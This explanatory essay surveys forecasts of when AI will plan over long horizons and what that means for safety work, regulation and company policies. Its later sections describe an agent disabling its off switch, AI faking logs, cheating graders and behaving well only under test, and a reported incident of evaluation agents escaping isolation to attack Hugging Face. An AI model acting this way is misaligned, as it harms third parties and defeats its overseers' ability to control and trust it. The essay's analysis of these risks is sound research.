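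Most jobs mix skills that play out over different periods, and the mixture greatly affects *H*. Suppose a share *q* of the training examples deals with behaviour that takes one second, the same share of the remainder with behaviour that takes ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. Cotra calculated an effective horizon of 15 minutes if *q* is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She was very uncertain which mixture was right, and noticed that differing intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement over dates among the people she spoke to.

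A year is about a million times longer than 32 seconds. If the computation available for training grows fivefold a year, it takes 8.6 years to grow a millionfold. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could therefore disagree by almost nine years because one thinks a model can learn to plan from half-minute lessons and the other thinks it needs lessons a year long. (Cotra's median amounts of computation are further apart than the horizons, by a factor of ten million, which would take ten years.)

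The formula may exaggerate the gap. In later reinforcement learning experiments, the experience a model needed was the sum of one part that grew in proportion to the horizon and another that depended on the task but not on the horizon. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* adds that the results support Cotra's assumption about how training computation grows with model size. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives another reason to expect a smaller gap. Running a company might have a horizon up to 100 million times longer than balancing a pole, but a developer could do most of the training on short tasks and finish with a small number of long ones.

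### What happened to the 2020 forecast

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040. Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her main error was underestimating the growth of *effective compute* (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms), which had nothing to do with planning. Her figures implied 3.6-fold growth a year, but between 2020 and 2025 it grew about 10.7-fold a year, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than she expected. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

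Faster growth also makes the planning question less important. With growth of 3.6-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes 10.8 years, and with 10.7-fold growth it takes 5.8. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year from there, it would reach the short-horizon median in about 2028, the medium-horizon median in 2031 and the long-horizon median in 2035. The growth may not last that long, since it depends partly on companies spending more every year.

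Astral Codex Ten concludes that the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the high and low estimates cancel out and leave the average near the medium one. That is true for a forecaster who spreads probability across the horizons as Cotra did. A forecaster who is sure that learning to make long plans requires training on long tasks, or sure that it doesn't, still gets a date several years from the average.

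The retrospective also treats the short hypothesis as refuted because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea back to Cotra's report, but Cotra measured the experience a model needs in training, while METR measures the tasks a finished model can do. If a model trained on half-minute tasks could then work for a week, that would confirm the short hypothesis.

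DeepSeek's R1 offers a rough check on how long training episodes need to be. It was first trained to predict the next token, which has a very short horizon, and later rewarded only at the end of each attempt. On the hardest contest problems, it wrote about 18,000 tokens. At the rate Cotra used for GPT-3 (300 billion tokens to 3,000 years of reading), that is about an hour and a half of experience, near the low end of her medium range. R1 then solved many disguised planning problems of a kind it probably hadn't practised. So at least for tasks with exact rules, learning to make long plans doesn't seem to require training episodes that last a year.

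### Extending the trend in time horizons

More recent forecasts often start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses it to predict when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought, every 4 months in Kokotajlo's estimate and every 4.5 in Lifland's.

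METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach it.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Time at 4 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
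| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, using data going back to 2019, but it has been closer to four months since 2024. These dates are for success in half of all attempts. METR's horizons for 80% success have been four to six times shorter, so reaching that level would take another eight to ten months at the faster rate.

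The calculation's starting point is also uncertain, because it is at the limit of what METR can measure. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, a month-long horizon is 20 months away starting from the lower figure and 5 months away starting from the upper one. Lee points out that with so much noise, the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

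A forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon advanced AI needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes AGI as having an "infinite" horizon, because it could do tasks of any length. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the forecaster has to assume either that the doublings speed up or that some finite horizon is enough. Kokotajlo chose a finite horizon. He cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

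Cotra, who now works at METR, argued that the necessary horizon may be much shorter than a year. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by December. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours and asked whether the measure would still mean much at that length.

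She reasons that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on the one before it. A month-long software project can have a design document and separate pieces of work, and a project that takes many people years nearly always has them. If every long project is a bundle of shorter ones, AI agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do it, keeping good enough records that none of them needed to understand the whole project.

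The argument is close to the accumulation hypothesis, and Cotra doubts that it fully works. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who don't know its wider purpose might itself take two months. Yudkowsky's 2013 example of a 747 wing raises the same difficulty, because whoever divides up the aircraft has to know how the parts will affect one another. Astral Codex Ten argues by analogy that if the average employee of an AI company leaves within a year, a chain of people with shorter horizons is already doing the company's long projects. But those employees inherit plans and judgement from colleagues who stay.

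Some forecasters have begun to rely less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up programming. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but it is clearer how much uplift would amount to an automated coder. The forecasters also no longer have to decide how far ahead the coder must be able to plan.

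### Easy checks, messy work and faster research

The length of task an AI can do also depends on how easily software can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It also gives a slightly less than 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. If both predictions are reasonable, even a horizon of decades on easy-to-check tasks doesn't mean that AI can run a research programme.

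Ordinary work at AI companies suggests later dates than METR's tasks do. If the starting point is the roughly three hours that OpenAI's agents could manage in the company's own research, instead of 16 hours, a month-long horizon is 23 months away at the faster doubling rate and 41 months away at the slower one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that even these estimates would be too optimistic, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extending METR's trend would predict. But four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks that staff give to agents may have changed during it.

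Evidence that points the other way appeared on 5 November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by well-specified tests, and that AI's own help was the main reason. The range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

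Several forecasters responded with much earlier dates. Kokotajlo wrote that the "intelligence explosion", or very rapid self-improvement, now seemed likely to happen in 2027. In March, Cotra had given only a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She later said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but also asked for far more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gave a somewhat less than 50% chance that a superintelligence able to automate all AI research would arrive in 2027, and thought some people were overreacting.

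AI could double the pace of research without being able to plan a year ahead, because agents that write code and run short experiments can speed up a laboratory while people choose the direction. If people remain better at choosing the direction, their judgement should eventually become the bottleneck. METR saw no sign of such a bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, where evidence about long-range judgement would probably have appeared.

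This feedback also complicates forecasts based on the separate-capacity view. If planning needs undiscovered parts, faster research might lead to their discovery sooner, even if the systems doing the research can't plan far ahead. The effect would be smaller if AI speeds up the programming but contributes few of the ideas, as happened in the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents.

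### Why some forecasters expect a slower path

Toby Ord said in July 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a century away. One of his reasons is that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI. Another is that the recent large gains in mathematics and programming came from training on problems with checkable answers. He suggested that an AI learning to run a café profitably in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones, which is an example of Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis.

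Ord's other reasons would apply even if planning were easy. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on chips, and a year's new books and papers add little to the text models have already learned from. Some expertise comes from living through events that happen once a decade, and running a million copies of a model doesn't make the next such event happen sooner. He also thinks AI may need further conceptual breakthroughs, which could concern planning or something else.

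LeCun's reasons are almost entirely about planning, since he thinks AI needs a new kind of world model. If he is right about this, the trend in time horizons should level off before it reaches the longest tasks, but he hasn't said where.

Forecasts can also differ because some concern a more demanding milestone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI could sustain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never come. Much of their discussion is about robots, tacit knowledge and what companies have an incentive to build, so people who agree about planning can still disagree about the date. A late forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster thinks planning is hard.

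### What the views predict

Each view about planning implies which trends a forecaster should extend, but none is enough by itself to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Each also leads to predictions that researchers can compare with the record of AI progress.

| View | What it implies for forecasts | What it predicts | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Earlier dates. Progress on judgement and short tasks is a good guide to long ones. | Better models in simple loops, with memory and checks, should handle steadily longer projects. | GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort with software that preserved more of its work. Agents completed all the engineering in two six-day research projects but made no substantial progress on the questions. |
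| Absorption | Earlier dates, possibly with little warning. Long-range planning could arrive through ordinary training. | Models should learn procedures that people once wrote for them, and apply them to longer and unfamiliar problems. | R1 learned to check its work and backtrack. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 disguised planning problems without tools. Open language models look only a short way ahead within a single pass. |
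| Separate capacity | Later dates that are hard to estimate. Scores on short tasks are a poor guide to long projects. | Progress should stall on unfamiliar or open-ended tasks until somebody finds the missing parts. | The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. Success in real work lags well behind METR's tasks, and there is little direct evidence about open-ended projects lasting months. |

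## When planning ability calls for safety work

Many people who work on AI safety see long-range planning as a sign of both progress and danger. A system that can overcome fifty obstacles to reach a goal may also be able to overcome people's attempts to stop it. So how early safety work has to start depends partly on how much warning there will be before AI can plan that well.

### Why planning is a marker of danger

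In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky defined an AI's aims as the states of the world that it makes calculations and plans toward, as a chess program does with checkmate. An aim in this sense doesn't require feelings or ambition. A planner could overpower people simply because they were in its way, just as a chess program captures pieces without hostility.

Suppose an AI agent scores 10 points for each day's work, and its operator plans to switch it off at the end of the third day. The agent could spend the first day disabling the switch, which scores nothing. If it looks three days ahead, working earns 30 points and disabling the switch earns 20, so it works. If it looks ten days ahead, working still earns 30 points but disabling the switch earns 90, so it disables the switch. This takes only a longer horizon, a way to reach the switch, a world model that predicts the operator's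 decision, and a score that doesn't depend on how the agent earns its points, even if nobody gave the agent a wish to survive.

A short horizon can therefore be a safety feature. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only *N* steps ahead, so it never works on capabilities that would help it only after that. It could still interfere in ways that work quickly. If the operator planned to switch the agent off after one day, even the three-day planner would score 20 points by disabling the switch and 10 by leaving it alone.

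Limiting how far ahead an agent searches isn't enough, and the limit has to apply to its value estimate as well. AlphaZero's search usually stops long before the end of a game, but its value estimate predicts the final result. An agent with a similar estimate could search only one day ahead, give a high value to having its off switch disabled, and behave as though it had searched ten days ahead.

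### How much warning each view allows

Suppose researchers need three years to learn how to control long-range planners, and tests first detect such planners six months before companies deploy them. To finish before deployment, the researchers have to start at least two and a half years before the tests detect anything. Waiting for a warning is safe only if the time between the warning and deployment is at least as long as the research takes.

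On the decomposition view, there could be very little warning before a capable planner appears. If a short algorithm turns a good recogniser into a planner, tests of the bare model understate what somebody could soon build from it. A tester who examined only AlphaGo Zero's network would have rated it more than 2,000 Elo points below the full program. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) makes a similar argument about language model agents. An agent that picks each step by how good it looks can do arbitrarily badly, and looking just one step ahead avoids some traps that catch every such agent. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) suggests another simple addition for a model that plans well but is bad at adapting its plans, which is a loop that has the model regenerate its plan as new information arrives.

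Adding an algorithm hasn't always worked, however. A breadth-first search ruined the performance of trained MuZero agents, and DeepSeek couldn't get its tree search to keep improving its model. Testers can also reduce the problem by adding a scaffold themselves, as METR does. But the result can depend heavily on which scaffold they choose, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. Testers would still have to leave a margin for software nobody has written yet.

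If the absorption view is right, tests of the finished model are more informative because outsiders have less to add to it. But planning could improve during ordinary training without anyone intending it, and a company might find out only after training the model. The tests also need to include enough long tasks. METR's earlier suite had so few that it could hardly have distinguished a model that can plan for a week from one that can plan for a year. A written chain of thought may give extra warning if people can read it and it reflects what the model is doing.

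Safety work has the most time if long-term planning is a separate capacity. McCluskey expects a period in which AI has mostly human-level abilities but is too short-sighted for rogue systems to be a major problem. He expects the most serious risks a few years later than he would if he judged AI by IQ-like tests. He has moderate hopes that AI assistants will speed up safety research for more than a year of that period.

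That period could end abruptly. A missing part may be hard to find but quick to install once found. By then, companies would already have powerful pattern recognisers and enough chips to run many copies, so the first good long-range planner might be far more capable than if planning had improved along with everything else. A forecaster who thinks planning is hard can reasonably expect danger to come later, but shouldn't assume it will come gradually.

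### The 2013 dispute over timing

The participants in MIRI's 2013 meeting disagreed about whether safety research could wait. According to MIRI's published summary, Karnofsky thought that many of the hardest problems, if they mattered at all, would be easier to solve later with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that development might be faster and harder to control than people would like, so there might be no time left to use the tools once they were much better. He also doubted that anyone could build AI that was both safe and extremely helpful with these problems.

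In the transcript that MIRI released, Karnofsky says the right laboratory is one "where you're able to poke your AI", whereas researchers in 2013 had only pure theory. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in a system's development they could add the results. Building safety in from the beginning would take less research but require persuading far more developers to cooperate.

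Karnofsky was right that better tools would make new kinds of research possible. Researchers can now change the plan inside a Sokoban-playing network and see it push the boxes to different places, which was impossible in 2013 because no such network existed. They can also test whether existing models cheat instead of arguing about whether future models might.

Yudkowsky's worry about time also looks better founded now. In the summary, Steinhardt expects that AI below human level won't have a huge impact on the development of later AI. METR's researchers have since concluded that AI is already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Tools that help safety researchers also help the people building more capable systems, so waiting for better tools gains time only if they speed up safety research more than they speed up that work.

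The two positions are easier to reconcile for some problems than for others. Researchers can put off work that depends on the details of a future design, such as finding where a particular network stores its plans. Training specialists and agreeing on laws need to start early, because both take a long time and better tools may do little to speed them up.

### Whether long-term planning would give AI an advantage

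In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that long-term planning might not make AI much more dangerous, even if someone built it. They thought the relevant contest would be between AI with long-term goals and people helped by AI with short-term goals. For example, they doubted that an AI chief executive would have a large advantage over a human one who had AI engineers and advisers.

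Their main reason was that much of the world is chaotic, so small differences grow into large ones. If the error in a forecast doubles every week, a planner that starts with measurements a thousand times more precise can see only about ten weeks further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Barak and Edelman expected AI's advantage to be greatest over intermediate periods, where extra intelligence improves the forecast, and to shrink over longer ones. They also cited Swedish army tests in which people who later became engineers, lawyers or doctors scored higher than those who became chief executives or politicians.

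Chaos limits detailed forecasts, but a long-term plan may not need many. A household can save money for a move without knowing which van it will hire, and a planner can gather resources and revise its plan as events unfold. Barak and Edelman's footnote on chess is also a difficulty for their argument. Teams of people and computers used to beat computers alone, but Barak and Edelman thought the human would probably be superfluous now.

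Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that AI would probably do best at short, well-defined tasks, and that relying on such systems could postpone the most serious dangers. But he thought the data on chief executives was very weak evidence, because their performance also depends on experience and on how companies choose them, and the test scores measure only some kinds of ability. His larger objection was that training on short tasks might produce long-term goals by accident.

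In Christiano's example, a company trains an AI to write software and judges the results by what users report in the first hour. The AI may learn to hide complaints or fake the logs. If the company discovers this weeks later, it can retrain the AI with the incident as an example of what not to do. The AI may then learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only tampering that people would later detect. The second lesson gives it a reason to consider what happens weeks later. Christiano roughly guessed a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using similar methods.

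The company could judge the code and the AI's explanation without waiting to see the results. Researchers call this process-based supervision. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* also calls it MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Christiano noted that running an engineer's code is a very useful way to check whether it works, so a company that relied only on reading it might fall behind its competitors.

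Christiano also described a second route, in which an AI happens to have some long-term goal during training. Once it is capable enough to understand its situation, it might perform well on its short tasks so that further training won't change the goal. From the outside, it would look the same as an AI that cared only about the tasks. He called this speculative and gave it perhaps a 25% chance of soon becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes.

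One participant in the discussion objected that companies would notice the tampering because some of it would fail and hurt their profits. Christiano answered that they could often train away the visible problem without removing its cause. Later evidence supports the first part of his story. R1 learned to exploit the model that judged its responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. Neither case shows that correcting short-term cheating produces a longer-term goal, the step on which his argument most depends.

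### A ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) would rather not wait to find out. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, they proposed banning developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build one.

Michael Cohen, who led the work, explained the proposal in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. The central example is an agent trained to maximise its reward. A sufficiently capable one can get more reward by taking control of whatever supplies the reward, then removing anyone who might interfere. Cohen accepted that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but said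 nobody yet knows how to build those and avoid the dangerous ones.

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), published by CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes a problem with the usual approach of testing each agent before release. A realistic test of whether an agent would escape human control might give it the chance to escape. A test in a fake environment works only while the agent can't recognise it, and an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until it ends. Cohen warned that such tests could work for years and then fail on the first agent able to recognise them.

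One objection is that the argument misdescribes reinforcement learning. *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post, points out that a reward can make a response more likely without the system valuing reward. This fairly describes how DeepSeek trained R1. But such training can still favour behaviour that interferes with the reward, even if the system doesn't want reward. The objection is stronger against the claim that every capable agent trained this way will single-mindedly try to secure its reward forever.

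The proposal also needs a way to tell which agents are capable enough to ban. Cohen suggested listing dangerous abilities and estimating the resources needed to produce them, with training computation as a crude proxy. He admitted that this would also stop some harmless systems. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that relying on training computation would miss agents that do much of their planning while they run. Counting run-time computation doesn't fully solve this, because agents can store results for later use or share the work with other agents.

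This problem is worse if the decomposition view is right. If a planner is a legal recogniser plus a page of code, a regulator has to control the recogniser or try to control the code. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since their actions should be no more effective than a person's. But he acknowledged that someone might retrain an imitator towards another goal and bring out abilities it wasn't using. A ban would be easier to target if the separate-capacity view is right, because regulators could focus on the missing part once somebody had found it.

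Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to 999 actions carry very little risk, regulators might allow 1,000. One advantage is that an agent's actions are easier to count than its effects on the world. However, even after 10,000 harmless runs, the chance of harm per run could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. That risk may be acceptable for booking vans, but not where a single failure could be catastrophic. An agent could also get around the limit by writing a long program in one action, or by leaving notes for the next agent to continue from.

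In 2013, Amodei made a related suggestion that storing as little of an AI's internal state as possible between steps would make it harder for the AI to manipulate people. Yudkowsky replied that whatever led the system to manipulate people the first time would lead it to do so again after a reset. A limit on actions has the same problem if each new run starts with the same model and goal.

Some researchers have proposed safer designs instead. In Cohen's design, an agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens. It might understand the outside world well, but would gain nothing by affecting it. He conceded that this would be inconvenient for some uses. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would form hypotheses and estimate how likely an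 answer is to be right, without persistent goals or long-term plans. A reader commenting on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* doubts it would stay that way, because a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself.

A milder option is to monitor agents before deciding what to forbid. Tech Policy Press's *AI Agents* supports giving each agent an ID before its release, an idea from Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and others. An ID would help investigators trace what an agent did, though it wouldn't stop a capable agent from doing it.

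### How company rules treat autonomy

AI companies' safety rules mostly restrict what a model can do in particular dangerous fields, and cover its ability to plan far ahead in less detail. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It lists long-range autonomy as a research category, which OpenAI studies but hasn't given the same kind of threshold.

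Planning ability can still count toward the other categories. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), the company plans to revise its rules, so the role of autonomy in them may change.

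Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 used task length more directly, with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR's estimates passed that range within about 16 months, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, although METR's tasks are easier to score than most real ones. A threshold based on task length can evidently be out of date soon after a company adopts it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company no longer promises to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate, unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

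Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) comes closer to Cohen's concern. It defines levels of "instrumental reasoning" by whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act secretly enough, to undermine human control. A model could reach such a level with quite a short plan.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* both appeared in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

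The agents kept up a complicated effort over many steps, worked around the barriers between them and built on one another's results. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can't yet cause serious trouble through sustained action. It also supports part of Cohen's argument about testing, since the agents did real harm during an evaluation. It doesn't support his claim that tests won't reveal dangerous tendencies, because this evaluation revealed them clearly.

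The incident is much weaker evidence of long-term goals. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, which is tied to their immediate task. No single agent needed a plan for the whole attack. Each could have done a short piece of work and left the result on the board for others, much as Cotra suggested agents might divide up a long project. McCluskey's short-sighted period could therefore include incidents like this one, even if it includes no attempt to take over the world.

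An agent would show better evidence of a long-term goal if it accepted a lower score on its current task to gain something it could use after the test, such as continued access. This would resemble the behavior of the agent that spends its first day disabling the switch. Investigators would have to follow an agent across several tasks to see this, and might miss it if they scored each task separately.
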